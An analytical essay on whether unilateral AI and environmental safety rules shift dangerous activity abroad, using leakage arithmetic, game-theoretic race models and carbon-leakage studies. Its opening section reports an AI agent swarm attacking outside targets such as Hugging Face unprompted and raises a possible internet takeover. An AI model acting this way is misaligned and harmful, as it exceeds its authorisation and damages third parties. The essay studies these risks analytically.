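# Does safety regulation move dangerous activity to less careful countries? The argument and the evidence

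## The argument and what it assumes

When a government proposes safety rules for a risky industry, opponents often reply that the work will move to companies in less careful countries. The country that adopts the rule would then lose business and influence, they say, while the danger would stay the same or grow. People have made versions of this argument about factory pollution, banking, shipping and embryo research. Technology companies have used it since at least 2018, usually naming China as the country that would take over, and it is now a standard objection to regulating AI. The argument is against unilateral restraint, meaning a safety rule or slowdown that one country or group of countries adopts without waiting for the others.

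### The dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay urging frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) to slow down. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their own successors. Second, a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked outside targets without being asked to, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators checking, but did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two could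 greatly reduce the risk. Garekar reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft had signalled agreement.

President Trump did not agree. He told reporters the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said on 15 September that there could be no moratorium on AI development because "then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

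Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken this position before the essay came out. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him saying at an event on 8 September that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". After the essay, he repeated that the United States had to stay ahead of China. But he also said that AI companies "can slow down any time they want to", as Pringle reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026), and Johnson said that companies that wanted to slow down should do so.

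These two positions are only partly consistent. If one American company slows down by itself, other American companies will probably fill the gap, and the national lead survives. If they all slow down together, the lead shrinks by the same amount whether a law or a private agreement caused the slowdown. So worry about China cannot by itself explain accepting a voluntary slowdown but not a compulsory one. Bessent also objected that the companies wanted the government to shield them from liability. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House, suspected "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals.

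Amodei had himself made the argument against slowing down eight months earlier, in a January 2026 essay that called it untenable to stop AI or even to slow it substantially. If every company in the democracies did so, he wrote, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way of convincing them to stop. He still has this worry, and his September essay proposes a slowdown that keeps the American lead, partly through tighter controls on China's access to chips. According to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Amodei then told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow.

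The two essays are easier to reconcile if we separate two dangers. The first is that a hostile government gets very powerful AI, and which country is ahead matters enormously for that danger. The second is that AI systems escape their developers' control, and an uncontrolled system may be about as dangerous in one country as in another. The events that changed Amodei's mind in 2026 were mostly about loss of control.

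Companies used the argument well before anyone proposed slowing frontier AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, has traced its use against antitrust and privacy law. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Zuckerberg also warned that requiring consent for facial recognition could leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2021 twelve former security officials signed a letter opposing a set of antitrust bills on national security grounds. *Politico* later found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. These interests are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

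### Five premises

Most people who make the argument state it in a sentence. Written out, it needs five claims:

1. Safety costs something. The rule makes the activity slower, dearer or less attractive at home.
2. The activity can move, or somebody elsewhere can replace it.
3. It lands somewhere less careful.
4. The harm crosses borders, or losing the lead does damage of its own.
5. Restraint at home does not lead other countries to restrain themselves.

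Each of these assumptions can fail separately. A rule that costs nothing to follow gives no one a reason to leave. Some activities are hard to move because they depend on people, machines or suppliers that are hard to find elsewhere. The receiving country may not be less careful; speakers in Washington tend to assume that China is, although it has AI rules of its own. The harm may also stay in the receiving country. A factory that pollutes a river takes that harm with it when it leaves, while a greenhouse gas or a downloadable AI model can do damage far from where it came from.

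The assumption people most often leave unstated is that one country's restraint has no influence on others. A country that restrains itself may set an example, gain something to bargain with, or slow down followers who depend on its work. Bessent told Congress in September that Chinese companies use distillation on closed American models, meaning that they train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, slower progress in the most advanced American models gives Chinese companies less to copy, and the US keeps some of its lead.

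The American government acts as if China can be influenced. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither step requires anyone to slow down, though, and Trump said at the time of the September agreement that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

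### Three ways for an activity to move

The word "move" covers three different processes, and evidence about one of them may reveal very little about the others.

Firms may relocate and do the same work in another country. An AI company, for instance, might train its next model in a data centre abroad. Lawyers call it regulatory arbitrage when a company arranges where or how it works so that a weaker rule applies.

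Foreign rivals may expand without any company moving. The restrained company does less, and a competitor in another country does more than it otherwise would have, perhaps because it can hire engineers or attract investors who would have gone to the restrained company.

Customers may switch supplier, which can happen quickly in AI because anyone can download and run the trained parameters of open-weight models. Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis that found that Chinese open-weight models released in the summer of 2026 came close to the best American models and were free to download and much cheaper to run. A business that finds an American model too restricted or released too late can use one of these instead. Switching spreads the use of a foreign model and may help its developer grow, but it does not by itself produce a more dangerous model than those that already exist.

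A study that counts departing companies will therefore miss customers who leave, and a survey of which models businesses use won't show whether a rival laboratory has hired a restrained company's staff.

In all three cases, only growth that the restraint causes should count. Chinese developers would go on improving their models whatever the United States did. If American activity falls and Chinese developers keep the pace they would have kept anyway, no activity has moved, but the United States has lost some or all of its lead. Much of what Trump, Johnson and Bessent said in September was about losing the lead, not about dangerous work moving abroad. The two complaints need separate treatment because either problem can occur without the other.

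### A test for whether restraint backfires

When activity does move, we can calculate whether restraint does more harm than good from two quantities. The first is the leakage rate, *L*. Economists use *leakage* to mean the part of a restrained activity that reappears in places the rule does not cover, and the leakage rate is the increase elsewhere divided by the reduction at home. It is 0 if nothing moved and 1 if everything did. The second is relative harm, *r*, which is the harm per unit of activity in the new location divided by the harm per unit where the rule restrained it. If the new location is equally careful, *r* is 1. If each unit does twice the damage there, *r* is 2.

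Suppose a rule reduces an activity at home by *A* units, each of which did harm *h*. Harm at home falls by *A* × *h*. Elsewhere the activity grows by *L* × *A* units, and each of those does harm *r* × *h*. The net fall in harm is the first amount minus the second:

*A* × *h* − (*L* × *A*) × (*r* × *h*) = *A* × *h* × (1 − *L* × *r*)

This is positive only when *L* × *r* is below 1, so the break-even value of *r* is 1 divided by *L*. Above that value, the restraint backfires.

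If a rule removes 100 units of an activity at home and 14 reappear abroad, *L* is 0.14, and each of those 14 would have to do about seven times as much harm as a unit did at home before the world was worse off. If a third of the activity reappears, the break-even point is three times the harm. If 90 units reappear, it is about 1.1 times, so the rule does net harm even when the destination is only slightly more careless than the home country.

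| Leakage rate (*L*) | Relative harm (*r*) at which restraint stops helping | Share of the home reduction that remains if *r* = 1 | Share that remains if *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | about 7 | 86% | 72% |
| 1/3 | 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.9 | about 1.1 | 10% | −80% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% | −100% |

Evidence that some activity moved therefore doesn't prove that a rule failed. If the leakage rate is low, an opponent of the rule has to argue that the destination is far less careful than the home country, while if the rate is near 1, a supporter has to argue that it is at least as careful. The rate is negative when a rule in one country also reduces the activity elsewhere, which might happen if foreign developers depend on copying the leader. In that case, the rule reduces harm no matter how careless the other countries are.

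For AI, *r* is much harder to estimate than *L*. Researchers can estimate *L* by counting companies, chips and customers. But the worst harms people fear from AI have not happened anywhere, so nobody can compare their frequency in two countries.

### What the test leaves out

The arithmetic adds up harm across the whole world, but governments answer to their own residents. A town gains from a clean river even if the factory now pollutes a river on another continent. A country that loses an industry, however, also loses wages, tax revenue and useful products. A national government may reasonably weigh these gains and losses, none of which appear in *L* × *r*.

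The test is also too strict on rules that make an activity safer at home. Suppose a rule halves the harm from each unit of an activity and drives a tenth of the activity out of the country, all of which reappears abroad. The remaining nine tenths now do 45% of the original harm, so the part that left would have to become 5.5 times as harmful as before to cancel the gain. *L* × *r* below 1 is the right condition for rules that only shrink an activity, such as a ban or a cap, but many safety rules also make the remaining activity safer.

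The formula also assumes that each unit of activity adds its own harm, which fits pollution fairly well. But if a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe, the total amount of activity matters less than the carelessness of the least careful developer able to build such a system, and how soon that developer could build it.

The largest omission is the advantage of being first, which is what Trump and Johnson care about most. That advantage depends on time, not volume. A six-month slowdown would leave a country with a nine-month lead still ahead but put one with a three-month lead in second place, and leakage could be zero in both cases. How bad second place would be depends on whether a lead in AI lasts and what the leader could do with it.

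### Abiri's reply

The main reply to the AI version of the argument comes from Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University School of Transnational Law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. His examples include a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but which never became law. Its supporters warned that the country would lose to China without it. Abiri does not dispute that there is a race. He thinks deregulation would deliver the security its advocates promise only if three assumptions hold, and he rejects all three.

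The first assumption is that extra speed produces a durable lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too fast for that. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and he sees little sense in giving up lasting protections for an advantage that disappears in months. The gap has since stayed small, at 2.7 percent according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which Qi cites.

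This is a good point against sacrificing safety for a lead, but it also creates a problem for Abiri. Rivals who are only slightly behind are best able to take over whatever the leader gives up, so a small gap makes leakage more likely as well as making a lead less valuable. Abiri was also writing before the speed-up that Amodei describes. If AI systems increasingly build their successors, a lead of a few months might widen, even though earlier leads closed. Nobody has yet shown that it would, but small gaps in 2024 and 2025 are weaker evidence about leads in 2027 than they would be in a slower field.

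Abiri next disputes the idea that rules greatly slow innovation. He argues that companies report smoother development under well-designed governance, that investment flows toward regulated markets, and that clear rules remove a paralysing uncertainty about liability. He credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. As he acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, so applying it to AI relies on analogy. His reply also works better for audits and incident reporting, which may take a developer little time or money, than for the kind of slowdown Amodei wants, which is meant to delay development however well the rules are drafted.

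The remaining assumption is that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. Abiri considers this over the near, medium and long term, a division he takes from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. In the near term, he expects deregulation to leave countries more exposed to cyberattacks and large-scale misinformation. In the medium term, he fears that AI will help small groups make biological weapons while governments dismantle safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the long term, he argues, competition to build human-level AI rewards developers for neglecting safety, and deregulation removes the means of controlling such systems.

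I find nothing in a foreign rival's carelessness that would weaken the point about DNA screening.

Screening at the supplier works the same way whether the customer used an American model or a Chinese one, but limits on training bind only the developers they cover. Abiri's case is therefore strongest for rules that guard the places where people could misuse AI, and weaker for rules that slow development in one country alone.

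His title refers to what happens when every government reasons in the same way. Each lowers its standards because it fears falling behind the others, and all of them end up more exposed. This pattern is usually called a race to the bottom. In the test above, a country that drops its own safeguards brings *r* closer to 1, but only by becoming as careless as its rival.

### The case that allies' rules help China

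The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, takes the opposite view of how much rules cost. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* applies the argument to rules made by allies of the United States, above all the European Union, that fall mainly on American companies. ITIF argues that these companies spend money and engineering time on compliance that they could have spent on AI, while Chinese competitors face no comparable burden at home and expand into the markets where American firms face the heaviest rules. ITIF says the result is "a vacuum that China is well-positioned to fill".

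ITIF supports the claim about cost with several examples. Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms, which ITIF equates to 355 engineers working for a year. The law's strictest duties apply to five American companies and one Chinese service. American companies have paid 83 percent of all fines under the EU's data protection law, although they supply only 10 percent of the EU's imports of information and communications services. Microsoft delayed the European launch of its AI assistant because it was unsure what the Digital Markets Act required.

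These figures show that rules can require significant money and time, which counts against the more optimistic parts of Abiri's case. They are weaker evidence about safety rules, because the two laws deal with competition and privacy. The comparison between fines and imports is also poor, because a company's share of imports is not its share of the personal data that the law protects.

The evidence that China gains is weaker. ITIF cites a RAND study in which Chinese language models went from 3 percent to 13 percent of the global market within two months of the release of R1, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This is strong evidence that customers can switch quickly, but they switched after a new product arrived, and the largest gains came in developing countries, where European law does not apply. To show leakage, ITIF would need a case in which a rule held back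 a Western product and its customers moved to a Chinese one. ITIF mentions only one delayed product, Microsoft's assistant, and names no Chinese product that benefited.

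## What economic and game-theoretic models say

Even without a documented case of the kind ITIF's argument requires, economists can use theory to estimate how much of an activity would move. The amount depends on how easily rivals can expand and how easily customers can do without the product.

### Replacement in a market

Suppose a rule takes *x* units off a market in which all sellers together sold *Q*. The product becomes scarcer, and its price rises by a small fraction *p*. Rivals, who held a share σ of the market, respond by selling more. If *e* is the elasticity of their supply (the percentage by which they expand when the price rises by one percent), they add σ*Q* × *e* × *p* units. Customers respond by buying less. If *d* is the size of the elasticity of demand, they give up *Q* × *d* × *p* units. The price stops rising once the two responses fill the gap:

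*x* = (σ*e* + *d*) × *Q* × *p*

Rivals supply σ*e* × *Q* × *p* of this, so the leakage rate is

*L* = σ*e* / (σ*e* + *d*)

Suppose rivals have half the market (σ = 0.5) and, for each 1 percent rise in price, they expand by 2 percent (*e* = 2) and customers cut their purchases by 1 percent (*d* = 1). Then *L* is 1 / (1 + 1), so rivals replace half of what the restrained seller withdrew. If the rivals lack the chips to serve more customers, *e* might be only 0.2. *L* is then 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 percent, and the rule would backfire only if the replacement were more than 11 times as harmful as the original.

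| Rivals' market share (σ), with *d* = 1 | Share replaced if rivals expand easily (*e* = 2) | Share replaced if rivals lack chips (*e* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 62% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 4% |

The value of σ depends on whom the rule covers. If one American company restrains itself, its rivals include every other American company, so σ is large. If a law binds all American companies, the only rivals left are foreign sellers. Replacement should therefore undo less of a law's effect than of a single company's pledge, but a larger share of that replacement will happen abroad.

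The formula is a special case of one that Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) derive for oil in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*. They average the supply elasticities of all sellers, weighted by market share, and a seller who cannot respond to the higher price adds zero to that average. They reject the claim, used to defend American drilling, that other producers replace every barrel left in the ground. That would happen only if customers bought the same amount at any price, or if rivals could expand without limit at the existing price. In their central estimates, withdrawing a barrel cuts emissions by 40 to 50 percent of what that barrel would have caused. They also adjust for how dirty the replacement oil is, as *r* does in the *L* × *r* test. If the withdrawn oil is dirtier than its replacement, emissions fall even when *L* is 1.

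The results are quite sensitive to the elasticities. The Ivey Energy Centre's *Leakage and Avoided Emissions from Oil and Gas Production* (2022) calculates a leakage rate of 23 percent in an example from Alberta's oil sands, using supply elasticities of 0.11 in Alberta and 0.15 elsewhere and a demand elasticity of 0.5. It also cites an earlier estimate of 65 percent for a similar case. Prest and colleagues recommend long-run elasticities because neither producers nor customers can adjust much within a few months. A study of AI that ended soon after a rule took effect would miss any data centres that rivals had not yet finished building.

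The formula is harder to apply to AI than to oil, because AI models differ in what they can do, whereas one barrel can replace another. Anyone can copy an open-weight model for free, so for everyday uses *e* may be large wherever customers have chips to run it. Training a frontier model takes far more chips, as well as scarce staff, so *e* is probably much smaller for frontier models. Researchers would have to estimate *e* separately for each case, along with how readily customers would do without. Like the *L* × *r* test, the formula also leaves out the value of being ahead.

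### When the activity falls abroad too

In the replacement formula, *L* can never be negative, because a higher price always encourages rivals to sell more. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) shows how it can be negative within a single company. In the paper's model, a multinational produces in Europe and elsewhere, and Europe puts a price on carbon. The carbon price gives the company a reason to shift production abroad, but it also raises the company's costs. The company therefore charges more, its customers buy less, and it needs less output from every location.

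Which effect is larger depends on two elasticities: γ, which measures how readily the company can substitute foreign production for European production, and η, which measures how strongly its customers cut their purchases when its price rises. In the model, the company's foreign emissions are proportional to its unit cost raised to the power γ − η, so leakage within the company is negative whenever η is greater than γ. If the carbon price raises unit cost by 10 percent, foreign emissions rise by 10 percent when γ is 3 and η is 2, but fall by about 9 percent when γ is 1.5 and η is 2.5.

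If the carbon price leads the company to develop a cleaner process in Europe, it may also use that process in its other factories. When the model includes this possibility, foreign emissions first rise with the carbon price, then fall as the company invests in cleaner methods, and rise again once the price is so high that too little production remains in Europe to justify the investment. An AI developer that sells the same model everywhere might be an extreme case, because any safety improvement it made to that model for one market would reach all the others.

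Because η covers every reason a customer might leave, including a cheaper rival, some of the sales a company loses when η is high may go to competitors who pollute just as much. Leakage can therefore be negative within the company even when there is positive leakage to other companies. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not capture leakage to other companies. Their data show no displacement within multinationals, but researchers would also have to track where the lost customers went to measure the change in total world emissions.

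### Competition between governments

The discussion so far has assumed that other governments' rules stay fixed. In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules to attract business. This is less inevitable in theory than politicians suggest. In *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988), Oates and Schwab modelled communities that compete for mobile investment, which raises local wages, by choosing a tax on capital and a standard for environmental quality. If all residents have the same interests, majority voting produces a zero tax on capital and an efficient standard, where residents value slightly cleaner air exactly as much as it costs them.

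This works because the residents who earn higher wages when a town relaxes its standard also breathe the dirtier air, so they stop relaxing it when the extra wages no longer make up for the extra pollution. If the town also taxes capital to pay for its schools, each new factory brings revenue as well as wages, so the town accepts more pollution to get it and sets the standard too low. The standard can also be wrong if residents differ, because someone living on a pension has less to gain from higher wages than a factory worker.

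*A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001) reviews the large literature that followed. The efficient result holds only if governments are too small to affect the return on capital, do not act strategically towards their neighbours, and can charge companies and residents for the services each receives. Models that relax these assumptions usually produce standards that are too lax.

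Standards can also end up too high. The legal scholar Peter Swire describes "not in my back yard" politics as the race to the bottom in reverse. A waste site may be useful to a whole country but unpleasant for the town that has it, so each town sets rules strict enough to push the site to another town.

The assumption that matters most for AI is that the harm stays local. Oates treats pollutants such as greenhouse gases, which have the same effects wherever they are emitted, as a separate case in which local governments cannot be expected to set efficient standards. A country that would suffer a tenth of the damage from an AI catastrophe has a reason to weigh only that tenth, even if no company could leave. *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* also distinguishes this problem from the race to the bottom, though people often confuse the two. When harm crosses borders, a state keeps the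 jobs while part of the damage falls elsewhere. Stopping companies from relocating would ease a race to the bottom but do nothing about cross-border harm.

How far competition lowers standards is an empirical question, and Oates found little evidence on it in 2001. He warned against inferring much damage from evidence that governments compete. Konisky and Woods have since examined 35 years of U.S. states' enforcement of mining and air pollution rules and found that states react to one another in the lopsided way that race-to-the-bottom theory predicts. This supports the mechanism but does not show how large the loss is. Measuring the loss would require estimating the standard each government would have chosen if businesses could not move.

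Governments setting AI rules also have a reason not to undercut each other too far. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025) argues that they must weigh the risk of regulatory arbitrage against the drawbacks of fragmentation, when companies face different rules in every market. According to the paper, this should push countries with similar interests towards common rules, although high stakes and conflicting interests push the other way.

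### Races to build AI first

Markets and tax bases reward the volume of activity, whereas much of the worry about AI is about who builds a very powerful system first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to do so. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI succeeds with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

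Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *k*, where *k* is its enmity towards the others. A team does not mind who wins if *k* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *k* is 1.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. By cutting its safety level by a small amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε / μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *k* times the safety level. But the team has also added ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1 / *n*. The gain and the loss balance when

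safety level = μ / (*k* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With μ and *k* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the risk to 80 percent. If two teams have half as much enmity, they choose complete safety. A higher μ also reduces the risk, because it makes skill matter more relative to skimping on safety.

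More information increases the risk. With two teams and the same values of μ and *k*, the risk rises from 50 percent to 67 percent, whether teams learn only their own capabilities or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. More teams usually increase the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

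Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a rule that binds only one team, but its effect can be calculated from their payoffs. If two teams know nothing about capabilities, μ and *k* are both 1, and a rule forces one team to choose complete safety, the other faces a slower opponent and has less reason to cut corners. Its best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, the risk of disaster falls from 50 percent to about 12 percent, and the restrained team still wins a third of the time.

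Now suppose that the rival always chooses 0.2, whatever its opponent does, and that the home team would have chosen 0.5 without a rule. Forcing the home team to be completely safe raises the risk from about 73 percent to 78 percent, because the careless rival wins nearly every time. The argument against unilateral restraint is right in this case but badly wrong in the first. Whether it holds depends on how careless the rival is and on whether that carelessness is fixed or a response to competition.

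Race models often leave this question out by making the players identical. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two powers, does the same and lists among its limitations that both players learn about safety at the same fixed rate.

A little experimental evidence suggests that rivals respond to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their opponent's previous choice into account, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If governments behaved like this, a leader that slowed down would give a follower less reason to take risks. But the participants were playing an idealised game, and a government that was behind might use the leader's slowdown to pull ahead.

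Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines how much one laboratory's restraint achieves when its rivals respond to it. Three laboratories divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the prize for all. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down less than it does, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. Gan notes that the rivals' response depends on how the prize is divided, and that they would not necessarily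 slow down.

These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the laboratories choose to race at that speed. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of competition produces that speed. The more useful result is that safety work and speed need separate rules. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, audits can lower the risk by increasing safety work, but they don't change how much each laboratory gains from going faster.

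### The length of the race

The models above assume that safety is desirable and explain why developers neglect it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when enforcing safety would leave the developers better off. In its model, developers work through a series of rounds, earning a small benefit in each and a large prize at the end. A developer can work safely, which reduces its payoff, or skip precautions and go *v* times as fast. Unsafe developers risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others begin safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Over time, developers imitate whoever does best.

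If the race is short, the final prize outweighs everything else. Two unsafe developers reach it *v* times as fast as two safe ones but keep their gains only if they avoid disaster. Both would be better off working safely if the probability of disaster is above 1 − 1/*v*. Without a rule, safe behaviour spreads only if that probability is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3*v*), because an unsafe developer who competes with a safe one takes the whole prize instead of sharing it.

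In Han and colleagues' model, when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the effect of enforcement depends on whether the risk that unsafe work causes a disaster is above or below two thresholds, about 33 percent and 78 percent. Between them, enforcement helps because all developers would gain from working safely, but competition drives them to neglect safety. Above 78 percent, developers work safely without enforcement. Below 33 percent, enforcement does harm by delaying the benefits of the technology.

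In a long race, the income from each round matters more than a distant prize, and safe developers usually do well without help. Developers can then be too cautious. Han and colleagues find that when the risk is low, encouraging developers to take more risks would improve welfare.

Welfare in this model is the average payoff of the developers. It excludes harm to the rest of the population, which makes the case for leaving developers alone look stronger than it otherwise would. The model's rules also apply to every developer. In a short race, a rule that bound only one developer would usually let an unsafe rival win the final prize, unless a disaster happened first. To use the model, a regulator would need to know how much time developers save by skipping precautions, how likely a disaster is, and how close the race is to its finish. These are among the things AI researchers disagree about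 most.

### When a race becomes a cooperation problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that many AI companies would prefer less risk but fear losing out if they act alone. This makes responsible development a collective action problem, in which each company would do its part if it could count on the others. A race can also be dangerous because each participant would rather take the risk than let anyone slow it down, in which case they have nothing to agree on.

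"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five conditions that make cooperation easier: companies trust one another, they gain a lot if all of them cooperate, they lose little if they cooperate and others do not, they gain little by exploiting a careful rival, and they all suffer if nobody cooperates. The third matters most for unilateral restraint. A country with a long lead, or one whose rivals lack chips, can go first and see whether others follow, because it would lose little if they did not.

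Askell and colleagues also question whether arriving first brings a large advantage, as every race model assumes. Followers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many industries they have ended up ahead. AI development may also have no end point, in which case companies would compete to stay ahead indefinitely. They would still be under pressure, but a company that fell a few months behind would not necessarily lose everything. Researchers could use past model releases to measure how much a developer gains from being first and how long the gain lasts.

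A regulator can assure companies that each will do its part when they cannot assure each other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. Weak safety standards can backfire, but suitable standards on both companies commit each to doing its part, which makes the product safer and better than it would be with no rule. In such a case, the rule creates no competitive disadvantage that would drive business abroad.

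*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of models of AI development and regulation, also finds that an arms race is not inevitable where institutions favour cooperation. Its examples include shared safety benchmarks and a proposal to share extraordinary AI profits more widely. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that although regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, this is hard to do beyond a country's borders.

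*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI without a regulator, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race. If it is high, racing is not stable, and the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe, even though a firm that is behind keeps racing to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

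This is the clearest case in theory for restraint that does not need a rival's prior agreement, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Such restraint depends on both sides recognising the danger and being able to see what the other is doing. If one government believes the risk is low, it has no reason to stop at the point the model predicts. When firms can hide new capabilities until release, cheating becomes more attractive, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to what others do later. Whether openness between American and Chinese developers would help therefore depends partly on how quickly each could detect and respond to a change in the other's pace.

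## Forecasts: simulations, company surveys and threats to leave

Governments usually have to decide on a rule before anyone can observe its effects, so they rely on forecasts. The most developed forecasts of leakage are for carbon prices. Economists make them by simulating the world economy, which lets them trace a price rise through many industries, countries and fuels, whereas the replacement formula covers only one market.

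### How a simulation of carbon leakage works

Most of these simulations use computable general equilibrium (CGE) models, sets of equations that describe all the markets in an economy at once. Economists start with data on what each industry in each region buys, sells and trades. They choose elasticities, which measure how strongly producers and customers respond to prices, then adjust the remaining numbers until the equations reproduce the data for a real year. This gives them a baseline without the policy.

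Next, the modellers put a price on carbon in one region and usually return the revenue to consumers there. Industries in the region burn less fuel, but their costs rise and they charge more. Some customers switch to foreign goods, so foreign factories expand and emit more. Cameron and Baudry (2022), in *The case for a Carbon Border Adjustment*, call this the competition channel.

The region also buys less coal, oil and gas, so world fuel prices fall and other countries burn more. This effect, the energy channel, can cause leakage even if no factory loses a customer. Similarly, if a rule led American developers to buy fewer AI chips, foreign developers might get them more cheaply, unless export controls blocked the sales.

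A computer then finds the prices at which supply equals demand in every market, and the economists compare emissions with the baseline to calculate the leakage rate. They can separate the two channels by running the model again with fuel prices fixed at their baseline level, which removes the energy channel.

These studies count tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, so *r* in the *L* × *r* test is always 1. If production moves to dirtier factories, the extra emissions raise *L* instead, so *L* can exceed 100 percent.

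### What the simulations find

*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) collected 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 studies. Without measures to prevent leakage, the estimates range from 2 to 41 percent. Most are between 5 and 25 percent, and the mean is 14 percent. When the simulated region also charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods, the mean falls to 6 percent.

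*The Impacts of Unilateral Climate Policy on Competitiveness* (Carbone and Rivers, 2017) reviews what CGE models predict for the industries most at risk, which use a lot of energy and face foreign competition. In these models, a policy that cuts a region's emissions by 20 percent reduces these industries' output by 5 percent and exports by 7 percent on average. The loss is modest, and not all of it is leakage, because some customers buy less instead of buying from abroad.

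The newest review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), gives a higher mean simulated rate of 27 percent, with a range from −8 to 90 percent. Its sample includes more models of single industries and of regional schemes, where leakage can be easier. For example, one simulation of California's carbon market, where power companies can import electricity from neighbouring states, gives a rate of 45 percent.

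Even with 27 percent leakage, world emissions fall by 73 percent of the reduction at home. So in a typical simulation, a carbon price cuts world emissions substantially despite leakage.

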